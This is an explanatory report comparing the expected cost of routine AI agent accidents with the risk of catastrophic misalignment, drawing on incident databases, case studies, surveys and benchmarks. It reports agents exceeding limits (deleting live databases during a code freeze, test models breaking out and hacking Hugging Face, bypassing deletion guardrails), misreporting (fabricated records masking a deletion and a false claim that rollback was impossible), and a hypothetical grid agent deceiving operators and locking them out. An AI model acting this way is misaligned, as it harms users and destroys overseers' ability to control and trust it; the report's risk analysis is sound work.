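# Comparing the total cost of everyday AI agent accidents with the risk of catastrophic misalignment

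## What is being compared, and in what units

AI agents are AI systems that plan and use tools to act, such as by editing files or moving money, with limited human supervision. They make mistakes, and the total cost of those mistakes grows as companies give them more work. Some researchers also think that an agent could come to pursue an aim that people would reject, and do so competently enough to kill very large numbers of people or wreck an economy. Accidents are frequent, mostly inexpensive and partly on record, whereas such a catastrophe has never happened and may never happen. The usual way to compare the two is by expected harm, which is the sum of every possible loss multiplied by its probability over a stated period.

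An accident from February 2026 is typical of everyday harm. A coding agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It ran a command that removes everything on a list of infrastructure, but the list was out of date, and the command deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) report in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that the data came back a day later from an internal copy held by Amazon's support staff.

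We have only conjecture about the catastrophe. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes coding agents that bypassed guardrails against deleting files and destroyed important ones. It warns that similar covert behaviour in military systems or critical infrastructure could be catastrophic. We can imagine, for example, an agent that balances the power supply of a large region and that training has left with an aim its operators would reject. It sends them normal readings while it locks them out of the backup controls, and by the time they notice, a winter blackout of several weeks has begun. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) summarises, then questions, a more sweeping scenario in which a superhumanly capable agent seizes power as a step towards whatever goal it has. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends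 the view that future agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks if misaligned.

### Four kinds of harm

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. An agent accident is harm that an agent causes through error or misunderstanding, not misalignment. A misalignment catastrophe is harm from misaligned AI that exceeds 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Those thresholds come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks.

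Other authors use "accident", "misalignment" and "catastrophe" differently, so their counts can't simply be reused. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes an older usage in which "accident" covered many harmful surprises, including reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training signal in a way its designers never wanted. Some misalignment would therefore count as an accident. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions, uses "misalignment" broadly enough to include failing to follow a clear instruction. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, insurers use "catastrophe" for losses starting at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars.

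Cause and size are separate questions, so there are four cells to fill.

| | Small (below both thresholds) | Catastrophic (above either threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An agent deletes one company's database | A defect in a widely used model makes thousands of agents fail on the same day |
| Misalignment | Agents under test break into another company's systems to pass the test | An agent with a hidden aim takes control of a power grid |

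The usual comparison is between the top-left and bottom-right cells, which leaves out the other two. "Small" also covers a wide range in this table, from a lost afternoon to a loss of $99 billion.

Small misaligned acts have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and data (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them, solving the test, so they count as misaligned only if the break-in itself is an aim that OpenAI would have rejected, which seems fair. According to Scientific American, an agent with a broad goal and real-world access can do damage without an agenda of its own. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent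 Incidents* where agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 18 of them from its own tests. It scores the cases for overreach and deception but does not give their costs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour in transcripts that people posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic.

The cost of such acts belongs in the yearly total of small losses, on its own line. The acts are also evidence about the chance of something worse. It is legitimate to use one incident in both ways as long as its cost is counted only once.

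Catastrophic accidents are more contentious. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) judge severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They reason that testing and other ordinary safety engineering have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well on AI. That analogy is weakest for correlated failures, in which many agents fail together from one cause. Trout and colleagues observe that nobody updates the minds of all employees at once, while over 80% of business deployments depend on three model providers. They cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty software update crashed computers around the world and cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. The outage involved no AI agent and no aim of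 any kind, yet its cost was within an order of magnitude of the $100 billion line. The cell for catastrophic errors therefore needs an entry above zero, even if small, and that entry should be counted with the accidents.

### The basic formula

For any one cell the calculation has the same shape:

expected harm = exposure × probability per unit × mean severity

Exposure is how much people use agents, counted in tasks, hours or actions. Severity is the size of a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents carry out 1 billion tasks in a year, that 1 task in 100,000 causes a loss, and that the average loss is $5,000. That makes 10,000 losses and $50 million of expected harm. The same formula works for a catastrophe if exposure is counted in years. One year times a 1 in 1,000 chance times a $100 billion loss gives $100 million of expected harm. In this invented example, the expected harm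 from catastrophe is larger than that from everyday accidents if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 2,000, and smaller if it is below. No number of years without a catastrophe could settle which is the case.

All three numbers have to describe the same kind of agent. If an analyst multiplies a failure rate from coding agents by the typical loss from agents that give financial advice, the result doesn't estimate the losses from either. It is safer to estimate losses for each category separately and then add them.

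Correlation between failures does not change the expected harm, because expected values add up whether or not the failures happen together. A shared defect that strikes many users on one day contributes as much expected harm as the same number of separate slips, given equal probabilities and losses. But correlation makes the total vary more from year to year, so there may be many quiet years and then a terrible one. If a few huge losses make up much of the total (a heavy tail), a short record can also badly understate the mean.

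### A case that is hard to classify

The table works only if someone can tell an error from a misaligned act. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It also generated about 4,000 fictitious user records, apparently in operations that masked the deletion, according to *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026). The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but this was false and he recovered the data.

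Trout and colleagues file the Replit deletion under "alignment failures", which they define as the pursuit of objectives that diverge from what the developer or customer intended, whether the cause is a failure of understanding or adversarial behaviour. The class therefore includes cases from both rows of the table. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also call the deletion a misalignment incident, which for them takes only one action against the user's intentions. Kaya and colleagues discuss it among agents' mistakes. An automatic classifier labelled the cause "lack of capability or robustness" and the intent "unintentional" in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) include the deletion among the 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*, but they put all 92 safety failures without an attacker into one class, whatever the agent was aiming at.

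Even with sharper definitions, some cases are hard to classify. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistaken if it does not realise that it is causing harm. Replit's agent had its instructions, which points towards misalignment. It is much less clear whether the agent "knew" that its commands would empty the database, even in the very broad sense of knowing that Shah and colleagues use.

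Hägele and colleagues offer a statistical test instead. They run the same task many times and split the error into bias squared plus variance. Bias is the error that repeats in the same direction, as it would if the system were consistently pursuing the wrong goal. Variance is the error that scatters from run to run, and they liken failures of that sort to industrial accidents. The test can't be applied to what happened to Lemkin in July, because nobody can rerun those events. Even in the laboratory, consistent error doesn't prove that an agent has an unwanted aim, since it could be misreading the same outdated file every time.

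The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what happened. It described running unauthorised commands and panicking at empty query results, but it had just misreported whether a rollback would work. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* recommends reconstructing such events from logs, database state and backups.

How an analyst classifies an incident changes which total includes its losses. Suppose a fifth of the invented $50 million in yearly losses comes from incidents like Replit's. If the analyst files them as errors, the accident total stays at $50 million, but if they are filed as misalignment, it falls to $40 million and the other $10 million counts as losses from small misaligned acts. A comparison of only accidents and catastrophes then leaves out that $10 million. An analyst who now counts 2,000 misaligned acts a year may also raise the estimated chance of catastrophe.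 At $100 billion per catastrophe, a rise of 0.01 percentage points adds another $10 million to the expected loss.

Replit's loss is probably best counted as an accident, because the deletion did the damage and nobody has shown that an unwanted aim caused it. The invented records and the false statement about rollback can still count as possible evidence of misalignment. It takes little work to calculate the totals with the loss in either category.

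Even a famous accident can lack a figure for its severity. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor with AI-generated text, lists economic and reputational harm but gives no dollar figure. It also describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin got the data back.

### Fixing the units

An analyst first has to choose a time period. A year suits accident records and insurance premiums, but Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about five years. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. That assumption is doubtful for this technology. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so an estimate for 2026 may be a poor guide to 2030.

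The comparison makes sense only if both totals cover losses to society as a whole, because a catastrophe would fall largely on people who had never used the agent. A business that deploys an agent can suffer damage to its own data, operations or reputation, and it can owe money to others, but neither figure measures the loss to society. When an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, a ruling made the airline honour the discount. The airline lost what the passenger gained, so society lost mainly the time and the legal costs. Both totals should also treat knock-on effects the same way. Trout and colleagues think that a disaster with some $100 billion of direct damage could reduce US output by several trillion dollars over five years. An analyst who counts that lost output should also count the working days lost when an agent deletes a database.

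The accident total can be gross, counting every accident agents cause, or net, subtracting the accidents people would have had doing the same work. Human staff also delete databases, and the net total could be negative if people would have caused more damage than the agents.

Money and lives are the hardest to put on one scale. Saeri and colleagues used a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) that covers both, along with intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy. A "substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties, or $1 million to $100 million. A "severe" one means up to 1 million deaths, or $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" starts above 1 million deaths or $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no obvious place. Saeri and colleagues do not intend the scale as an exchange rate, and they warn that the markers at one level may not be equivalent and that experts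 may have had different kinds of harm in mind. If it were used that way, the catastrophic threshold would value a death at $100,000, far below the values that governments use. It is more practical to keep deaths and dollars in separate columns until the end, then convert at a stated value per life.

The comparison matters because money for safety is limited. Saeri and colleagues cite the advice in ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then divide effort in proportion to expected harm. That rule is a starting point at best, because the next dollar should go wherever it prevents the most harm. In the toy example, a $1 million programme that prevents a tenth of the accidents saves $5 million a year, while a $1 million programme that cuts the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth of its value saves $1 million a year, even though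 the catastrophe total is twice as large.

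## Collecting records of what agent accidents have cost

The $50 million of accident losses in the earlier example was invented, and nobody has a real figure yet. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026), an article for the consultancy Oxford Economics, says that no one knows the total cost of AI incidents because no one tracks them consistently. Public databases, companies' own accounts of their failures, court files, insurers' claims and surveys of firms each record some of the cost. These records overlap and have different gaps, so an analyst can't simply add them together.

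### Public databases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who submit cases mostly from the news. Trout and colleagues treat its count as a minimum, since a case is included only if a journalist covers it or someone sends it in. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to collect news articles and an AI model to write the summaries and labels. By mid-September 2026, the monitor held about 17,629 incidents and hazards.

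Very few of those are agent accidents. A "hazard" is harm that could plausibly happen, so a speech can qualify. Entries from three days in September 2026 include a warning about espionage from China's minister of state security, a UN appeal for AI regulation and a battle between naval drones in the Black Sea. The monitor also has an entry for a survey by the security company SailPoint, *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025). SailPoint reported that 80% of firms using agents had seen "unexpected behaviors", which may not have cost them anything.

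These databases rarely include dollar figures, partly because of how they are built. The OECD's labels cover the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, such as "economic/property", but not an amount. The news stories that the databases draw on usually appear within days, before the victim has worked out its losses, and the victim has little reason to publish the figure later. Much of the cost is also staff time that nobody bills for. US companies must discuss AI risks in their public filings, but Alfi and Cone find the language too generic to show how often things go wrong or how badly.

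A large sum in a database entry may have nothing to do with agents. One of the September entries mentions $126 million, which is Iowa's settlement with Meta over social media's effects on children.

### Cyera's count of 188 cases

The most ambitious attempt to filter these records is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 publicly reported records from September 2023 to May 2026, using the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and discussion threads. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

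The 188 cases are 2.6% of the records. This is a share of reports rather than of tasks, so it isn't an accident rate. The published categories are 59 cases of weak or bypassed access controls, 22 of exposed data and 137 of "real-world damage". They add up to 218, which matches neither total. Some cases may fall into two categories, or some may involve attackers, but the article doesn't explain the difference. The 137 cases of damage consist of 65 deletions, 30 disruptions of service, 23 silent corruptions of data and 19 financial losses.

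Some of the examples may not be agent accidents. In one, 3.7 million customer records from an AI support system at Sears were exposed because a database or interface was open to the public. A person could have made that mistake with any software.

The financial examples are more useful, though small. Three records each list a $47,000 bill from a runaway loop, and a coding agent that kept retrying a failed task spent $4,200 in three hours. The total is about $145,000, but the identical bills suggest that the three records are versions of one story, in which case it is about $51,000. An AI trading agent also lost 62% of its capital in 17 days, but its starting capital is unknown, so the loss can't be added to the total.

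Cyera has a commercial interest in a high count. Two months after the count appeared, its series *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) promoted Agent Guardian, a new product for the problem the count describes. Halamish and Tokarev argue that they see only a fraction of the cases, since firms often keep quiet about leaks and excessive permissions. That is plausible, and Trout and colleagues also expect companies to hide failures. The count may therefore wrongly include some cases and miss many others.

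The trend is just as hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More use could explain the rise, but so could people posting more often about agents' mistakes.

### What individual cases cost

Confirming a case requires establishing both that the loss happened and that an agent caused it. The table shows these separately.

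| Case | The loss | The AI system's part | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Confirmed: about 30 hours of disruption, data recovered | Confirmed by the customer and its hosting company | None |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Confirmed: finished edit lost, premiere postponed | Unnamed sources blame an agent; the broadcaster denies it | None |
| Amazon's cloud cost tool, December 2025 | Confirmed, though its extent is disputed | Unnamed sources blame an agent; Amazon blames access settings | None |
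| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Confirmed: several outages | Amazon accepts that bad AI advice played a part in one | None |
| Air Canada, flight booked in 2022 | Confirmed by a tribunal | Confirmed, but a chatbot, not an agent | C$812.02 |
| Runaway computing bills | Claimed | Claimed | $47,000 (three reports) and $4,200 |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | Claimed, but the user still held the money | Claimed | About 1,446 USDT moved |

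*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes an accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds.

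PocketOS's host, Railway, explained how the deletion happened in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The agent found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the whole account. It sent the delete command through an older interface that carried it out immediately, whereas Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. The command also made PocketOS's backups appear to be gone, but Railway kept separate backups off site and restored the data within 30 minutes of speaking to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane.

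Crane first said that three months of reservations were lost. A report in the AI Incident Database describes that early stage, when staff were rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails and expected the work to take weeks. A month after the accident, Halamish and Tokarev still described some data as permanently lost. Railway has a reason to play down the damage, but Crane, who had reason to complain, also says he got the data back. An analyst who relied on the earlier accounts would estimate the cost of months of missing records, when the loss was about 30 hours of disruption to a small company and its customers. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), gives no dollar figure for the loss.

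On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start in November on the channel TV4. Its unnamed sources said that the production company had given the agent access to the server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) puts the loss at many hundreds of days' work. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) quotes TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blaming a "human factor" and a failed backup. She said that the raw footage survived but that the team would have to edit the whole season again.

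Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the AI claim as disputed from the first day, and by the time Priestley (2026) wrote *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, TV4 had denied it. Landymore notes that Lindqvist's words don't rule out some AI involvement, since a person could have made the mistake while using an AI tool, but this possibility isn't evidence that it happened. The loss is real and belongs among the claimed agent accidents until someone shows what carried out the deletion. Nobody has published its cost. At an assumed $500 a day, 500 days of editing would cost $250,000, not counting any cost of the delay.

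The size of these losses depended more on backups than on what was deleted. PocketOS lost a whole live database but recovered it from a spare copy, while the television producers must repeat months of work because they had no backup. A record of what an agent deleted is therefore a poor guide to severity unless it also includes what the victim could restore.

Amazon's outages also raise the question of what counts as a loss caused by an agent. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report about a 13-hour interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Four unnamed people said that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions. It says that the interruption was "extremely limited", affecting one cost-tracking service in one of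 its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries. It denies outright the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, since someone can give an agent too much access and the agent can then do the damage. If Kiro ran the deletion, the outage counts as an agent accident in a cost estimate, whoever is to blame. Amazon says, though, that the cost to customers was close to nothing.

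In March 2026 Amazon's shop had four serious incidents in one week, including six hours in which customers could not check out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that someone removed the phrase before a meeting. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. By that account, the outage is at most a borderline agent accident, because a person acted on the tool's advice. Given the shop's size, the six-hour failure may well have cost more than all the other cases in the table combined, but Amazon has not given a figure.

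Only one amount in the table has been confirmed by a court or tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case of the invented refund policy, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. The case falls just outside the definition of an agent accident because the airline's chatbot took no action on the passenger's behalf.

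The cryptocurrency case does involve an action by the agent. According to a user's complaint that Halamish and Tokarev cite, Claude Code was told to close one trading position and instead moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency tied to the dollar, between two of the user's own accounts. That figure is the amount transferred, not an amount lost.

### Court files and insurance claims

Court records are useful because courts can compel evidence and opponents challenge each other's figures. But a company whose agent wipes its own data often has nobody to sue, and many disputes end in private settlements. Settlement amounts may also be well above or below the harm, because they are paid to end a dispute.

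Trout and colleagues drew on a database of AI litigation at George Washington University. Of its 415 entries, 411 remained after they removed duplicates, and 217 of those concerned generative AI, chatbots or agents. Of these, 173 were filed between 2023 and 2025. The totals cover many kinds of grievance, including newspapers' copyright claims, and a filing shows only that someone alleged harm. The sample leans towards the United States.

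Insurers' claims files are probably the best source of dollar amounts, because an adjuster checks the loss before the insurer pays. They omit losses at uninsured firms and the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. They are also hard to search for accidents involving AI. Trout and colleagues say that most of the risk from agents falls under silent cover, meaning policies that may pay for AI losses because they don't mention AI. A cyber insurance claim for a deleted database might not show that an agent was involved.

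Insurers' files are also private. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool them in a shared incident database, as the industry has done for cyber losses. They also propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous reporting scheme modelled on NASA's for aviation.

### Surveys of losses at firms

Surveys can capture losses that firms never publish, and their figures are far larger. WitnessAI, which sells AI security, commissioned a survey of 200 vice presidents of various ranks and 100 top executives, all decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI security incidents cost large firms millions, study finds*, reports that 43% put the cost of AI-related incidents over the past year at $2 million or more, and 17% put it between $10 million and $24.9 million.

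Taken at face value, those answers imply a mean loss of at least $2.2 million per respondent. This minimum assumes losses of only $10 million for each of the 17%, $2 million for each of another 26% and nothing for everyone else. Across 300 respondents, the total is at least $660 million, thousands of times the $145,000 in runaway bills that Halamish and Tokarev list. Either firms hide nearly all their losses or the survey's figures include much more than agent accidents.

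Both are probably true, but the survey's wording alone can explain a lot. It asked about "security or operational" incidents related to AI, which include incidents with no agent involved, and an attack on a company's chatbot could count as well as an agent's own mistake. 86% of respondents had investigated at least one incident, but an investigated incident may not have caused any loss.

The answers are also somewhat hard to reconcile. Only 21% said that their single most significant security incident had cost $1 million or more. If the two questions covered the same incidents, at least 22% of respondents passed $2 million in a year without any one incident reaching $1 million, and each would have needed three or more expensive incidents to do so. That is possible, but rough guesses could produce the same pattern. Many respondents probably had no cost records to consult, since only 18% said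 that their security team had listed and approved all their agents, and fewer than half said that their chief financial officer actively modelled AI-specific risk and return.

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Token Security is more relevant because it asked about incidents that agents had caused. Claw Times, summarising a report in Infosecurity Magazine, says that 65% of organisations had at least one such cybersecurity incident in a year. The reported consequences included exposed data (61%), disrupted operations (43%) and financial losses (35%). If those percentages cover only organisations that had an incident, about 23% of the whole sample lost money. The summary doesn't give the size of the losses, and a "cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents" could include cases where an attacker tricked the agent.

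Neither survey provides a usable average loss per accident. A better survey would ask firms to choose one recent incident, report whether an attacker was involved, and list the hours of work and invoices that resulted.

### Are incidents growing more slowly than use?

Even if nobody can measure the total cost, it may be possible to learn whether agents are becoming safer per unit of work. Road safety analysts do this with deaths per mile driven. In an appendix, Trout and colleagues try to build a similar measure for advanced AI from public data for 2023 to 2025. They make one index of incidents and one of usage, setting every series to 1 in its first year where data allow and then averaging the series.

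The incident index combines four series:

- generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures on content complaints, moderation and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- lawsuits about generative AI

The usage index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, with spending counted twice.

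By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, growing by roughly 100% and 350% a year respectively. The ratio of incidents to usage was therefore 0.196, a fall of about 80%. When Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation with one or two series removed, the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception measured incidents using only the two companies' own disclosures, which are missing much of the 2023 data.

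This is decent evidence that recorded trouble has grown more slowly than use, but weak evidence about agent accidents. The two company series mostly measure misuse by customers and companies' efforts to catch it, including harm the companies prevented. The lawsuits include copyright disputes. Most of the usage series count people talking to chatbots, but accident costs depend on how much companies use agents. Removing one or two series at a time tests whether the result depends on them, but it can't show how agent accidents have changed, because none of the series tracks them.

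Trout and colleagues call the validity of the incident index weak and say that three yearly points can't establish a statistical trend. They suspect that news outlets increasingly ignore routine failures, which would make the ratio fall even if agents were no safer. Better detection at AI companies would raise the ratio by adding recorded incidents. When they compared OpenAI's moderation figures with messages to ChatGPT, that ratio fell only to 87.5% of its starting value between 2024 and 2025, a much smaller improvement than in the headline result.

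Even if incidents per unit of use really fell by 80%, accidents could still cost more in total. The incident index almost quadrupled, so the yearly cost would have too if the average loss stayed constant. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of losses, and Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

### Deaths and injuries

As evidence of growing severity, they contrast invented refund policies in 2022 with wrongful death suits in 2025 and 2026. But most current death suits concern chatbots, not agents that act. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), a mother alleges that a companion chatbot contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old make a similar allegation about ChatGPT. How far the conversations caused the deaths is in dispute. These cases matter a great deal for AI safety in general,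 but adding them to a total for agents that edit files or move money would mix two kinds of product.

Searching incident databases for deaths can also turn up deliberate harm. The OECD's monitor labels an entry about Russia's AI-equipped drones in Ukraine with both physical injury and death, but people use those drones as weapons. Halamish and Tokarev include driverless taxis that stopped in large numbers and stranded passengers. Driverless vehicles have also killed people, including Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. An analyst who counts such vehicles as agents should put them on a separate line, because their exposure can be measured in miles, unlike that of most other agents.

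No account of the cost cases in the table mentions a death or injury. This is some evidence that accidents with software agents have so far led mostly to lost money and time, but indirect harm would be easy to miss. If an agent deleted a clinic's appointments and a patient then missed urgent treatment, the clinic might record only a computer outage.

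## Estimating a yearly total from incomplete records

An analyst can estimate a yearly total from scattered records in two ways. The first is to scale up the recorded accidents to account for unreported ones. The second is to apply the basic formula to the number of tasks that agents carry out, without using the records. Each method needs a different number that nobody has measured well, so it would be mildly reassuring if the two totals agreed.

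### Scaling up the reports

Suppose that databases hold 200 agent accidents for one year and pick up 1% of all accidents, which would mean that about 20,000 happened. The 1% is invented, and the real reporting rate is hard to find. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that, without AI developers' internal monitoring data, nobody can tell how much scheming goes unreported. The same is probably true of accidents.

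Researchers who count killings have a similar problem, and they can sometimes estimate the missing cases from the overlap between two lists. Say that list A has *a* cases, list B has *b*, and *m* cases appear on both. List A then caught a share *m/b* of the cases on list B. If the lists are independent, it should have caught about the same share of all cases, which gives

total ≈ a × b / m

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2015) explains that the more the lists overlap, the smaller the total is likely to be. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used this kind of method to estimate killings by law enforcement officers in 2003–2009 and 2011. One official programme recorded 3,620 deaths and another recorded 3,385. Together they covered 5,324 different deaths, so 1,681 were on both lists. The formula gives about 7,290 deaths, close to the Bureau's own estimate of 7,427. The Bureau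 estimated that 28% of the deaths were missing from both lists.

That estimate is probably too low. HRDAG's *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* argues that a death on one list is usually more likely than other deaths to be on the second, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

For AI incidents the problem is much worse, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both collect news reports. If 100 of 1,000 accidents reach the news, and each database independently picks up 80 of those 100, about 64 will appear in both. The formula then gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, which is the number of accidents that reached the news. The other 900 have no effect on the estimate.

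Merging more sources doesn't help estimate the number of missing cases if the sources draw on each other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines accident records from many countries in aviation, where reporting is far better than in AI. Even so, it doesn't estimate the missing cases from the overlap between lists, because the collections that could serve as a second list are already among its sources. Cyera's count has the same weakness, since it drew on both AI databases.

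A useful second list would have to come from somewhere other than the press, such as insurers' claims or companies' own logs. Company filings don't work. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that US-listed companies disclose, but a filing counts as a match if it mentions the relevant type of risk, even if it doesn't describe the incident, so the matches can't serve as *m* in the formula.

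### From missing accidents to missing costs

Estimating the yearly total requires both the number of missing accidents and their average cost. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) treats the number of unrecorded incidents and the number of deaths in each as separate unknowns. Estimates for agent accidents should also separate number from cost, because people tend to report the dramatic ones. Suppose that 200 of 20,000 accidents are recorded, and that these cost $50,000 each, or $10 million in all. If the 19,800 missing accidents cost $2,000 each, the true total is about $50 million. Multiplying the recorded cost by 100 would give $1 billion, because it assumes that the missing accidents cost as much as the recorded ones.

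Scaling up the number of recorded accidents also multiplies any errors in the records. If 1% of accidents are reported, each false record adds 100 accidents to the estimate. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to check 253 reports of agent incidents against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 reports, usually by changing a number, a date or a model name. Two reports conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

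One record can also cover many events. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because three of the entries each described many. They treat database counts as a lower bound on harm and prefer to estimate trends, reasoning that a constant bias affects both years being compared equally. Estimating trends helps less if reporting habits are changing, as Trout and colleagues suspect.

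### Multiplying usage by failure rates

The second route doesn't depend on accident reports, but it needs a failure rate, and tests of agents measure several different things under that name. The usual score is average success. For example, two agents might each succeed on 80% of attempts, but one always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100, while the other has an 80% chance at every task. A company can learn to keep the first agent away from the 20 tasks it can't do. The second agent may fail at any task, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row on the same task is only 33%.

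*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running each task five times. Each task's score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its runs that succeed, and the agent's consistency is the average score over all tasks. The agent with fixed strengths scores 1. An agent with the same average success that succeeded in exactly four of five runs on every task would score 0.36.

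Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall, and even the newest often failed tasks that they had completed in another run. An agent that succeeds when a company tries it once on each task may therefore fail the same tasks later.

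Neither average success nor consistency measures harm. Refunding the wrong amount costs somebody money, so it does more harm than giving up on the refund. Rabanser and colleagues score harm separately, multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the severity when it does. This is like the expected harm formula, but with severity as a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 instead of a sum of money. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

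Other tests measure harmful actions directly and find high rates. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding products harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and recorded whether the agent did something outside the request, such as deleting the only copy of some passwords. It did so in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs. The product mattered more than the model: Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a product that stops to ask for permission and in 27.7% in a more permissive one. But every scenario contained a trap, which most real requests presumably lack.

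Wang and colleagues show how much the trap matters. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline tests, each with the hazard that the report blamed. For nearly all of them they also built a copy without it. In the Replit case, the hazard was a set of software tests that used the live database. Across five models, agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The rate in real use is therefore roughly

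share of tasks with a hazard × harm rate when a hazard is present

If 1 task in 10,000 contains a hazard and agents fail to avoid it a quarter of the time, harm occurs in 1 task in 40,000. Applying the 25% to all 10 billion tasks would give 2.5 billion accidents, which is absurd. The runs without a hazard don't give a realistic rate either. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 1 of 549 such runs, which would mean 18 million accidents in 10 billion tasks. But one event is too few to establish a rate, and Wang and colleagues modelled all of these runs on work that had already gone wrong somewhere.

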